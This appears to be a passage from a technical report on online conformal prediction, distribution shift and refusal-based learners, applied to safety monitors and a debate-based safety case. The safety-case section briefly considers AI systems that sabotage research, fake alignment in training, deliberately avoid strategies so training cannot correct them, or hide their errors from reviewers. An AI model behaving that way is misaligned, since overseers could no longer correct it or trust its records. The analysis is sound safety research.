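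Robust bandits offer less protection against harm than the Bayesian guardrail. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is small on average, but it could consist of 1,000 rounds with the worst possible outcome. The learner is also optimistic by design, choosing the option with the best guaranteed reward that its limited experience has not yet ruled out. The simpler algorithm even prioritizes any option for which it cannot yet identify a possible outcome. In a bandit problem, a bad choice affects only one round. If a bad choice could have permanent effects, someone would have to remove the dangerous options before learning began.

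## The case for correcting errors during deployment

A company that runs a monitor can learn of some of the monitor's misses as they happen and tighten the threshold after each one. If it learns of every miss immediately, a simple rule for adjusting the threshold keeps the long-run error rate near its target on any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the rule. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this rule. The proof needs neither a true hypothesis nor exchangeable data, so it covers every kind of distribution shift, including shifts that the system itself causes.

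### Moving the threshold after every error

Take the network that predicts a car's stopping distance, with a prediction set that reaches q metres either side of the prediction. Split conformal prediction would fix q using a calibration set. A simple adaptive version starts from some value q₁ and changes it after every stop:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true distance and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and η is a step size in metres. With α at 10%, a miss widens the set by 0.9η and a hit narrows it by 0.1η, so the changes balance when there is one miss for every nine hits.

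If we add up the updates over T stops, all the intermediate values of q cancel, leaving

number of misses − αT = (q_{T+1} − q₁)/η.

The number of misses above the target therefore depends only on how far the threshold q has moved, and that distance is limited if the network's error never exceeds B metres. When q reaches B, the set cannot miss, so q falls, and when q is below zero, the set is empty and always misses, so q rises. This keeps q between −αη and B + (1−α)η, so the error rate over T stops is within (B+η)/(ηT) of α, without any probabilistic assumptions.

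Gibbs and Candès adjust the error level instead of the threshold. At each step, their method sets the threshold to the 1−αₜ quantile of recent scores, then updates the level to αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ). By the same cancellation, the error rate after T steps is within (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT) of the target. With α and α₁ at 10% and γ at 0.005, the value of γ in their experiments, this bound is 181/T. It is this large mainly because it also covers having too few errors, which matters less for safety. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) limits excess errors alone to (α+γ)/γ, which is 21 errors here, however long the system runs.

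### From a dry road to snow

Suppose the network's errors on dry roads are spread evenly between 0 and 5 metres, so a threshold of 4.5 metres misses 10% of the time. Then it snows, and the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres. The old threshold now misses 55% of the time, and it would have to rise to 9 metres to bring the miss rate back to 10%.

With a step size of half a metre, each miss adds 45 centimetres to the threshold and each hit removes 5. On average, each stop closes 5% of the remaining gap. The chance of a miss falls from 55% to about 32% after 14 stops and to under 15% after 45. The car should average about 8 misses in its first 20 stops on snow, compared with 11 if the threshold had not changed and 2 if it had been right from the start.

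Over 1,000 snowy stops, the adaptive threshold misses about 109 times and the fixed one about 550 times. The nine misses above the target follow from the formula, since the threshold had to rise by 4.5 metres in steps of 0.5 metres. The adaptive threshold could have missed at most 111 times even if an adversary had arranged the weather, as long as no error exceeded 10 metres.

A larger step adapts faster but makes the threshold less stable. In steady snow, with a step of half a metre, the chance of a miss varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A step of 5 centimetres reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 points, but the system makes about 90 extra misses when the snow arrives. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a similar bound for steps that shrink over time, which let the threshold settle while conditions are stable. Once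 the steps are small, though, the threshold will respond slowly if conditions change.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. They examined 12 stocks and presented four on which a fixed level clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed level lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks, and its coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each prediction independently had a 90% chance of covering the true value. In a second test, they predicted the 2020 US presidential vote in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped each time the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%. In both tests, the true answer arrived before the next prediction.

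### From prediction sets to decisions

A prediction set that contains every possible answer is never wrong, so a safe threshold always exists. Because a safe decision isn't guaranteed to exist, *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to decisions by assuming that a sufficiently cautious setting is safe.

Let λ measure how aggressively a system acts, and let ℓₜ be its loss at step t, between 0 and 1. The update is λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ), with step size η > 0, so the system becomes more cautious whenever its loss exceeds the target ε. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family of decisions "eventually safe" if, for some setting λˢ and number of steps K, the average loss is at most ε over any K consecutive steps in which λ stays at or below λˢ. The condition allows for delay because a robot may need several steps to change course.

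Under this condition, λ can never fall below λˢ − Kη. To get there it would have to spend K steps in a row below λˢ, but its average loss over those steps would be at most ε, so it would not end lower than it began. Adding up the updates as before shows that, for every t from K onwards,

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λˢ)/η + K)/t.

With a target of 5%, a starting point one unit above the safe setting, a step size of 0.1 and K = 5, the average loss over 1,000 steps is at most 6.5%.

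Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a crowd of pedestrians taken from recorded video. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. At three of four learning rates, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, although it came within 1.3 metres of someone each time. At the lowest rate, it collided with a pedestrian even though its average distance was 3.3 metres, well above the target.

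The test also shows that a safe setting can be hard to identify. One of the comparison planners used adaptive conformal inference to predict where people would go and avoided those areas. When the areas grew so large that no path remained, the robot stopped, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe setting may not exist and that finding one requires domain knowledge. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could do more damage than one that carries on.

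### Continued training in the debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the idea of correction to a whole AI system. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside a company, working in an offline datacentre, and the danger is that it sabotages the research. Developers train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge decides who is right. The sketch rests on four claims:

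1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate will not drift past ε, a slightly higher limit.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes with an error rate of ε.

The third claim plays the same role as exchangeability in a conformal guarantee. Buhl and colleagues support it with continued training. The developers use debates to assess every answer and action during deployment, and they retrain the system at regular intervals with the same rewards as before. As evidence, they would have to show that they update the system often enough and that the updates reach every copy.

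No equivalent of the cancelling sum supports this claim. Adaptive conformal inference changes one number, in a direction known in advance to be safe, whereas retraining changes billions of weights, and no setting of them is known to be safe. Retraining can also correct only the errors that the debates reveal. Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic mistakes by the human judges and about a system that deliberately avoids certain strategies in training so that training cannot reinforce them. They say that current techniques cannot support a strong version of the argument.

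The sketch also requires a low-stakes setting, where a small number of errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues take a formal version from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause and k the number of decisions between training rounds. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss relative to an aligned system over T decisions would be of order ρk√T. An error rate of ε′ that training cannot remove adds ρε′T.

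Over a million decisions, with retraining after every 100 and ε′ at 0.1%, the first term is 100,000ρ and the second is 1,000ρ, ignoring constants. Slow correction could therefore cause 100 times as much loss as the errors that remain after training. Retraining after every ten decisions would cut the first term to 10,000ρ. But if a single decision could destroy everything at stake, the loss would be unacceptable even with retraining after every decision.

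Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in high-stakes settings. The fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because developers can no longer rely on training to correct errors after they happen. Developers would need other evidence that the system will not behave differently once deployed, for example because it only pretended to be aligned during training. Buhl and colleagues add that "the low-stakes claim probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". They suggest, among other things, applying the correction to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. This would catch some errors before they do harm, though they do not expect it to repair the fourth claim completely.

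### What a time average leaves open

A predictor can meet a long-run target without using the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a predictor as a baseline. For 90% coverage, the baseline outputs nine prediction sets that contain every possible outcome, then one empty set, and repeats. A monitor could similarly block every output for 99 days and none on the hundredth. If harmful outputs arrived at a steady rate, it would miss exactly 1% of them, all on the hundredth day.

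*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a similar predictor and proposes ruling it out by also requiring low regret relative to the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Angelopoulos and colleagues write in their textbook that long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for when the data are arbitrary. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues that long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. A safety case that relies on long-run coverage would also have to show how the misses are spread over time and how much harmless output the monitor blocks.

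Controlling the average too tightly can make individual predictions less reliable. If a prediction set has a steady 10% chance of missing, the number of misses after 10,000 predictions will typically be about 30 above or below target by luck alone. The adaptive threshold in the snow example always keeps the count within 21 of the target. To do this, it has to compensate for luck by widening the set after an unlucky run, even if nothing about the road has changed.

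*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when guaranteeing a long-run error rate on every sequence makes coverage less accurate on independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee requires the error rate after T predictions to be within a multiple of T^(−β) of the target. On independent draws, the chance of a miss then deviates from the target by a total that, at best, grows like √T for β up to 1/2, the same rate as for split conformal prediction, and like T^β for larger β. An algorithm that achieves this uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the long-run limit requires.

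This practical compromise would let a team keep its calibrated threshold and accept an error rate that differs from the target by about 1/√T, or one percentage point after 10,000 predictions. The team would lose little if the data were well behaved, and would still have a guarantee if they were not.

### Late, missing and mistaken feedback

Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that their method needs the true answer after every prediction, and that in many settings the answers arrive late or in batches. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study forecasts whose outcomes appear τ steps later. In their version, the adjustments split into τ separate sequences, each updated once every τ steps. With τ = 5, the sixth level depends on the first, not on the four in between. Each sequence must adapt to a shift separately, so the bound on the total number of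 extra misses grows in proportion to τ.

It is better to keep a single threshold and update it whenever an outcome arrives than to run separate sequences. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that the error rate is then within B/(ηT) + (d+1)/T of the target, where d is the longest delay. In the stopping-distance example, a delay of 99 stops raises the limit from 21 misses to 120, whereas running 100 separate sequences would raise it to 2,100. The extra 99 misses are hard to avoid, because conditions could change just after a stop and make every prediction wrong until the first outcome arrives. Similarly, an AI system that takes thousands of actions an hour could make thousands of mistakes before a reviewer reads the first log.

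It is often impossible to follow up every case. Wang and Simeone consider a team that can keep only K cases open while it waits for their outcomes. Their method chooses at random which cases to follow and gives the observed outcomes more weight to make up for the missing ones. The gap from the target shrinks like (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), where d is the delay and T is the number of predictions. With a delay of 100 and a million predictions, ignoring constants, the gap is 1 percentage point for K = 1 and 0.1 points for K = 3, compared with 0.01 points if the team could follow every case.

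Random selection matters because the feedback a company gets without seeking it is a biased sample. A harmful output that gets past the chatbot's monitor counts as a success unless somebody recognises the harm. If users and reviewers notice only half of these misses, the rule holds the *recorded* miss rate at 1% while the true rate settles at about 2%. If a new kind of attack produces harm that nobody recognises, the threshold will drift towards leniency, because the records contain only successes. Random audits of the outputs that were let through would reveal the first problem but not the second. An AI system that hid its errors from reviewers would also make the threshold too lenient, even though the proof would still hold for the recorded errors.

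### Guarantees that hold at every moment

Even with instant and perfect feedback, the harm from an error comes before its correction. In the snow example, the miss rate is worst at the first stop. One response is to require that the number of misses never exceed its quota. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, gives the example of a factory that must repair every omission immediately and earns the budget for one repair with every tenth part. The factory cannot spend this budget before earning it, so a good average later does not help.

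A system can meet this demand on any sequence by giving the full prediction set whenever its quota is used up. At a target of 10%, the first nine sets must be full. A monitor that may miss 1% of harmful outputs must block everything until 99 harmful outputs have appeared, the same number that split conformal prediction needs for calibration. Liu proves that the demand enlarges the sets further, even if the data are independent and the team knows their distribution exactly. Over T predictions, the smallest possible total increase in set size grows like log T if the team judges it at one time fixed in advance, and like √T if it judges the worst moment in hindsight. In both cases, the average increase per prediction shrinks towards zero.

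Liu's quota limits the misses that actually happen, which partly depend on luck. Fang instead studies the true miss rate at each step, the probability that the set will miss given everything known when the system issues it. The result covers any process that generates data, any time t, and any procedure whose prediction set at time t is certain to be bounded. Fang proves that, for every ε between 0 and 1, there is a second process that looks the same until the system has issued the set, but under which the set's true miss rate is at least 1−ε with probability at least 1−ε. The proof moves the next outcome so far away that a bounded set will almost certainly miss it.

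Without assumptions about the shift, therefore, no procedure with bounded sets can keep the true miss rate of each individual set below the target at any useful level of confidence. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that allows at least some outputs, because the next harmful output could look exactly like the ones it allows.

Fang gives a method that, with probability at least 1−δ, keeps the *running average* of the true miss rates at or below the target α at all times and under any shift. It counts the misses so far, adds a margin for chance variation, and abstains by issuing an unbounded set whenever another miss would put the total above what the target allows. Any procedure with this guarantee must abstain, with probability at least 1−δ, at each step before 1/α. For a target of 5%, that means each of the first 19 steps.

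Fang simulated 10,000 periods, with shifts after periods 4,000 and 7,000 and with the target and δ both set to 5%. The table shows the median, over 500 runs, of the highest average true miss rate reached at any time.

| Method | Average since the start | Average over the last 500 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 7.9% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Fang's methods | 3.9% | 0.1% |

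Split conformal prediction did badly even though it recalibrated continually on 1,000 recent cases. Adaptive conformal inference recovered much faster, but its error rate still exceeded the target. Fang's method, which controls the average error rate since the start, kept that average below 5% in every run. It abstained in 16% of periods before the first shift and 3% afterwards, and its bounded sets were at most 7% wider than those of adaptive conformal inference.

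The guarantee for the last 500 periods required the method to abstain far more often, in 96% of periods. A target of 5% allows only 25 misses in 500 periods, and the margin for chance alone is larger than 25. The method can therefore issue only about 25 bounded sets in each window. A company could promise a low average miss rate over a monitor's whole deployment with a modest number of abstentions. To promise the same for every recent window of fixed length, it would have to hand nearly all decisions to people, unless it limited how long the promise lasts or assumed something about how the data can change.

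## What each assumption buys when the distribution changes

A team that wants a low error rate at every moment has to assume something about how the data can change. It can assume that its hypothesis class contains the truth, or that deployment resembles calibration. Both assumptions connect old data to new, so a guarantee that relies less on one has to rely more on the other.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

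Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The straight line with the smallest mean squared error is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180, or a typical error of about 0.07. With plenty of calibration data from the same range, split conformal prediction gives 90% intervals that extend about 0.12 either side of this line.

If the inputs in deployment lie between 2 and 3, the line is too low by 2.2 at x = 2, by 6.2 at x = 3, and by 4 on average, so the conformal intervals cover none of the true values. This is a covariate shift, because the relation between x and y has not changed. Another straight line, 5x − 37/6, would have a mean squared error of only 1/180 on the new inputs, but the old data give no reason to choose it.

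A learner that considers only quadratics can recover x² from any three training points, and its predictions are exact at x = 3 or x = 3,000. But data between 0 and 1 fit x² and a curve that follows x² up to 1 and then flattens out equally well. The quadratic learner rules out the second curve by assumption. An engineer might have good reason to make that assumption, since a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed as long as the tyres grip in the same way. Without such a reason, the extrapolation is unsupported. The Bayesian harm bound extends to entirely new contexts in the same way, by assuming that one theory in the class is true everywhere.

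### How far a correct model class carries

Real data are noisy, so the learner has to estimate the curve. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study covariate shift when the class contains the true relation between input and label. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor, even though it makes no adjustment for the shift. With n training examples and d parameters, its excess loss on the new distribution is, with probability at least 1−2δ, at most a constant times

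Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)·log(d/δ)/n,

once n is large enough. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices for the training (source) and deployment (target) distributions. They measure how strongly each parameter affects the fit on each distribution. The trace, Tr, is large if predictions in deployment depend on parameters that the training data determine poorly. The two distributions need not overlap at all.

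Suppose the labels in the example have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the class of quadratics, the trace is 3 if the deployment inputs lie between 0 and 1, and about 3,170 if they lie between 2 and 3, so the learner needs about a thousand times as much data to predict equally well on the new range.

The number of examples needed rises steeply if the learner considers a larger class. Cubics, quartics and quintics include x² as a special case, so realizability still holds. Bringing the typical error between 2 and 3 down to 0.1 takes about 3,200 examples with quadratics, 226,000 with cubics, 17 million with quartics and 1.4 billion with quintics. Between 0 and 1, moving from quadratics to quintics only doubles the number of examples needed.

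Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are expressive enough that the assumption of a correct class is approximately true. But their theorem also assumes that the training data determine every parameter (formally, that the Fisher information is positive definite). A large neural network usually violates this second assumption, because many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well and can disagree on other inputs. Making the class large enough to be sure it contains the truth therefore does not make the theorem apply to such a network.

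### Reweighting when the class is wrong

A learner restricted to straight lines can still adapt to some shifts. Suppose the deployment inputs stay between 0 and 1 but larger ones become more common, with density 2x. The best line for this distribution is 1.2x − 0.3, with a mean squared error of 1/300. A learner that ignores the shift settles on x − 1/6 however much data it has, and its error stays at 1/180.

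The remedy is to multiply the loss on each training example by the density ratio w(x), which is how common the input x is in deployment divided by how common it was in training. Here w(x) is 2x, so an example at 0.9 counts nine times as much as one at 0.1. Ge and colleagues prove that unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong predictor when the class does not contain the true one, and that the weighted version converges to the best predictor in the class for the new distribution. Their proof requires the density ratio to be bounded. Weighting cannot help with inputs between 2 and 3, because the training data contain no examples there.

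If the class contains the truth, the same predictor is best under every distribution, so the learner gains nothing by weighting some data more heavily, and doing so generally wastes data.

More flexible models reduce the need for weighting but do not remove it. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, analyse kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the data grow, the fit converges to the class's best approximation of the truth, but which approximation is best depends on how the learner weights the inputs. Even a flexible class can omit the truth, for example if it contains only smooth functions and the true relation has a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that extra capacity brings a model closer to containing the truth, which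 would explain why large networks often cope better with covariate shift.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can use the same density ratio to correct its threshold. Suppose a team calibrates its road-sign reader on 1,000 pictures, 800 clear and 200 foggy, and then deploys it in autumn, when 60% of pictures are foggy. A threshold that misses 5% of clear signs and 30% of foggy ones has a 10% error rate on the calibration set. In autumn, the same threshold has a 20% error rate.

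Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a share of the total weight. For a new input x, the share of case i is

pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The new case gets the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold is the smallest score q such that the shares of the calibration cases scoring at most q add up to at least 1−α. In the example, w is 3 for a foggy picture and 0.5 for a clear one. At the old threshold, the 60 foggy misses and 40 clear ones make up 20% of the weight, so the team has to raise the threshold until the misses make up about 10%.

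The proof changes one step of the usual argument. Suppose we see all n+1 cases without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. After a covariate shift, a case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its density ratio, so a foggy picture is six times as likely to be new as a clear one. The cases with scores at or below the weighted threshold have a total chance of at least 1−α, which gives the usual guarantee.

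Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aircraft wing noise, which they resampled to create a known shift. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Coverage varied more between trials with the weighted intervals, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. A common approximation of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 500 for the thousand road-sign pictures.

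Inputs that are rare in calibration are a greater problem. If the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α, no finite threshold is high enough, so the prediction set must include every label. With a 1% error limit and 1,000 calibration cases whose weights average 1, this happens to any input more than about ten times as common in deployment as in calibration. For inputs that could never have appeared in calibration, the density ratio is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

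The method assumes that the team knows how the distributions differ, rather than that they are the same. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a large set of unlabelled deployment inputs may be enough to estimate the density ratio. Estimating it is easy for two kinds of weather and much harder for images or text. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the same proof works for any shift if w may depend on the label as well as the input, but estimating such a ratio would usually require labelled data from deployment.

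Label shift is an exception. Some labels become more common, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so the density ratio depends only on the label.

The standard method also assumes that the deployment distribution is independent of the data the team drew, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. An AI agent that uses its calibration data to choose its next actions violates this assumption. The paper describes extensions that allow the new distribution to depend on the data, but they still require a model of that dependence.

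### A small shift of unknown form

A team that cannot describe the shift may still believe that it is small. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much coverage conformal prediction can lose in this case. The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

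Let Z be the whole sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The team fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data. Coverage is then at least 1−α minus

Σ wᵢ·d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change the joint distribution, so the loss is zero for any weights. If the cases are independent, d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

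The team can use the bound to work out how many old cases to keep. Suppose the cases are independent and the distribution moves by at most 0.001 in total variation from each case to the next. If the team gives a weight of 1 to the N most recent cases and 0 to older ones, the bound on lost coverage is 0.001·N. That is 50 percentage points for 500 cases and 1.9 points for 19, the fewest cases that allow a 5% error limit.

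Lower error limits require more cases, which leaves less room for drift. With 99 harmful outputs, the minimum for a 1% limit, allowing for drift raises the chatbot monitor's guaranteed maximum miss rate from 1% to 10.9%. To keep that increase below one percentage point, the company would have to know that the distribution moves by no more than about 0.0001 from one harmful output to the next.

Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the distributions of the scores. A network's errors on two very different sets of photographs can have almost the same distribution, for example if only the background has changed and it doesn't affect the network's output. A correct model class can help conformal prediction by making the scores similar even when the inputs don't overlap. If a learner has estimated the quadratic accurately and the noise is the same everywhere, its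 errors between 2 and 3 will be distributed much like those between 0 and 1, so its conformal intervals would roughly keep their coverage. The straight line's errors on the two ranges have no values in common, so the bound allows a total loss of coverage, and the line's intervals do lose all their coverage between 2 and 3.

Fixed weights suit small shifts of unknown form, while density ratios suit shifts that may be large but have a known form. An error in the density ratio can reduce coverage even when there is no shift, whereas fixed weights keep the full guarantee on exchangeable data.

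### Refusing to answer on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that may decline to answer does not need the training and test distributions to be similar if its hypothesis class contains the true classifier. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give a learner n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. An adversary who knows the classifier may choose the test inputs. The learner then decides which test inputs to answer.

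Their algorithm, Rejectron, first picks a classifier h that fits the training data. It then looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on many test inputs. If it finds one, it stops answering wherever the two disagree and searches again, until it finds no more.

The true rule agrees with h on the training data, so it is a possible rival. If h were wrong on many of the test inputs the algorithm still answers, the search would find the true rule, or another rival that disagrees with h at least as often, and continue. The algorithm never refuses a training example, so it is unlikely to refuse many new inputs from the training distribution.

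Let d be the VC dimension of the class, which is 1 for the email filter's cut-offs. With probability at least 1−δ, the share of test inputs that the classifier answers wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs that it refuses are each at most

√((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For an email filter with 10,000 labelled messages, 10,000 test messages and δ at 5%, this is 5.4%. The bound on the error rate was about 0.1% when deployment matched training and some cut-off was perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than order √(d/n) for every class and every pair of distributions.

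The guarantee limits refusals only on ordinary inputs. The share of deployment inputs that the classifier refuses can be higher by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, so a classifier facing entirely new inputs might refuse them all. How much it refuses depends on the class of functions the learner considers. On the noiseless curve, for example, a learner that considers only quadratics can answer everywhere because only x² fits the data. If it considers all continuous curves, it must refuse every input beyond 1, because other curves that fit the data give different values there.

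In an experiment with handwritten letters, the adversary took images that a classifier had got wrong and repeated each one thousands of times with tiny changes. SelectiveNet, an existing method that sets its refusal rule without using the test inputs, answered many of the repeated images wrongly. A simple version of Goldwasser and colleagues' approach trains a second network to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. This version kept both errors and unnecessary refusals low, because thousands of near-copies of one image are easy to distinguish, as a group, from the training inputs.

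### The price of a small misfit

The argument for Rejectron fails if no rule in the class is perfect, because the best rule may then disagree with some training labels and be excluded from the search. Suppose ten kinds of message each make up 1% of the training mail, all labelled honest, but one of the ten is really fraud. The best rule blocks only that kind, so it disagrees with 1% of the training labels. An adversary sends a test batch containing the ten kinds in equal parts, correctly labelled. The learner cannot tell which kind is fraud. If it treats all ten as honest, it gets 10% of the batch wrong. If it refuses all ten, it refuses 10% of ordinary mail. Each kind it refuses lowers the expected error on the batch by one percentage point and raises the share of ordinary mail refused by one point.

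In general, if the training mail includes 1/√η kinds of message that each make up a share η of it, errors and refusals must add up to about √η. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes and distributions, every learner's error rate on test inputs plus its refusal rate on training inputs is at least √(η/8), even if one rule has an error rate of at most η on both distributions. They also prove that Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this bound if it is given η. The table shows the bounds from these two theorems with unlimited data.

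| Error rate of the best rule (η) | Lower limit on errors plus refusals | Rejectron's guaranteed error rate | Rejectron's guaranteed refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 96% | over 100% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 30% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.35% | 2.8% | 5.7% |

An agnostic learner with unlimited data would approach an error rate of η if the distribution did not shift, but under an arbitrary shift, even a class that is right 99% of the time gives an almost useless guarantee. This is the clearest case in which dropping realizability requires more similarity between the distributions.

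Random mistakes in the labels do much less damage than systematic ones, which more data of the same kind cannot reveal. If a true rule is in the class and every label's chance of being flipped is below some fixed bound less than one half, the learner can use extra training data to work out the correct labels and recover its original guarantee.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Finding a rival classifier can be computationally infeasible, even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject the whole test set. The learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution, with probability at least 1−δ. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs,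 it must accept with probability at least 1−δ, so it can't meet the requirements by always rejecting.

Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the input features. If all the moments up to some degree nearly match, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and accepts. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the test inputs. The guarantee therefore carries over to any test distribution that passes, provided suitable polynomials approximate the true rule. In the line-and-curve example, the average input is 0.5 in training and 2.5 in deployment, so the learner would reject.

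If the class does not contain the truth, the guarantee also depends on λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. The best error bound the learner can guarantee is then a constant times λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues (2024) prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. The learner cannot compute λ because it has no labels from the test distribution, so accepting a test set does not by itself certify a particular error rate. Realizability would make λ zero, but without it the developers must argue on other grounds that λ is low.

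Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, give the first efficient learners of this kind for neural networks. They measure error as the root of the mean squared error, and a learner that accepts has an error of at most

opt + λ + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error in the class. They make no assumptions about the test inputs, though they do limit how extreme the labels can be. They also require well-behaved training inputs, for example ones whose extreme values are very rare.

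The same formula applied to straight lines shows what λ adds. For the curve y = x², with training inputs between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 2 and 3, opt is 0.07. The best compromise between the two ranges is the line 3x − 7/6, so λ is about 1.16. To accept, a learner would have to guarantee an error of about 1.24 plus ε. The line x − 1/6 has an error of 4.2 on the new range, so a learner that fits this line has to reject.

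The running time of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' method is polynomial in the number of inputs and 1/ε for networks with bounded inputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid units (smooth switches between two values). For general networks, it can grow exponentially with k^1.5/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer. With 100 units, two layers and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method fits its own predictor, using a form of polynomial regression, and guarantees that this predictor does nearly as well as the best network in the class. It does not certify a network that developers have already trained, so a company that wanted the guarantee would have to deploy the predictor instead of its network.

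Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting whole test sets is computationally no easier than refusing individual inputs, if the learner has to work for every training distribution. A learner that rejects a test set has found a difference between the test and training inputs. Their method turns that difference into a weak test of whether a single input came from the training or test data, and combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. The method refuses to answer in regions where almost all the inputs come from the test set, and uses the learner's own classifier in regions where the learner accepts. It can assign any label in regions with almost no test inputs, because mistakes there hardly affect the test error.

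Researchers already had evidence that refusing individual inputs is computationally hard for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The equivalence implies that accepting or rejecting whole test sets is then hard for them too, even if no input lies close to the threshold. The evidence rests on the difficulty of learning DNF formulas (lists of alternative conditions, any one of which is enough), which Klivans and colleagues (2026) describe as a long-standing open problem. Efficient learners of this kind therefore need assumptions about the training distribution, even when the class contains the correct rule.

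More informative data can replace those assumptions. Klivans and colleagues (2026) show that a learner can efficiently learn halfspaces and refuse unfamiliar inputs, whatever the training and test distributions are, if it can choose training inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set. A developer could pay reviewers to label selected cases, but the proof still assumes that a single halfspace labels every input correctly.

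## Whether exchangeability holds in deployment and can be checked

Once a company has labelled some of its system's outputs in deployment, it can measure how well a conformal guarantee held. Researchers have done this for business records, medical images and language models. Coverage was usually close to its target when the deployment data matched the calibration data. When the data changed, coverage ranged from nearly perfect to almost zero, and standard tests for distribution shift did not predict how high it would be.

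### Eight tasks through the pandemic

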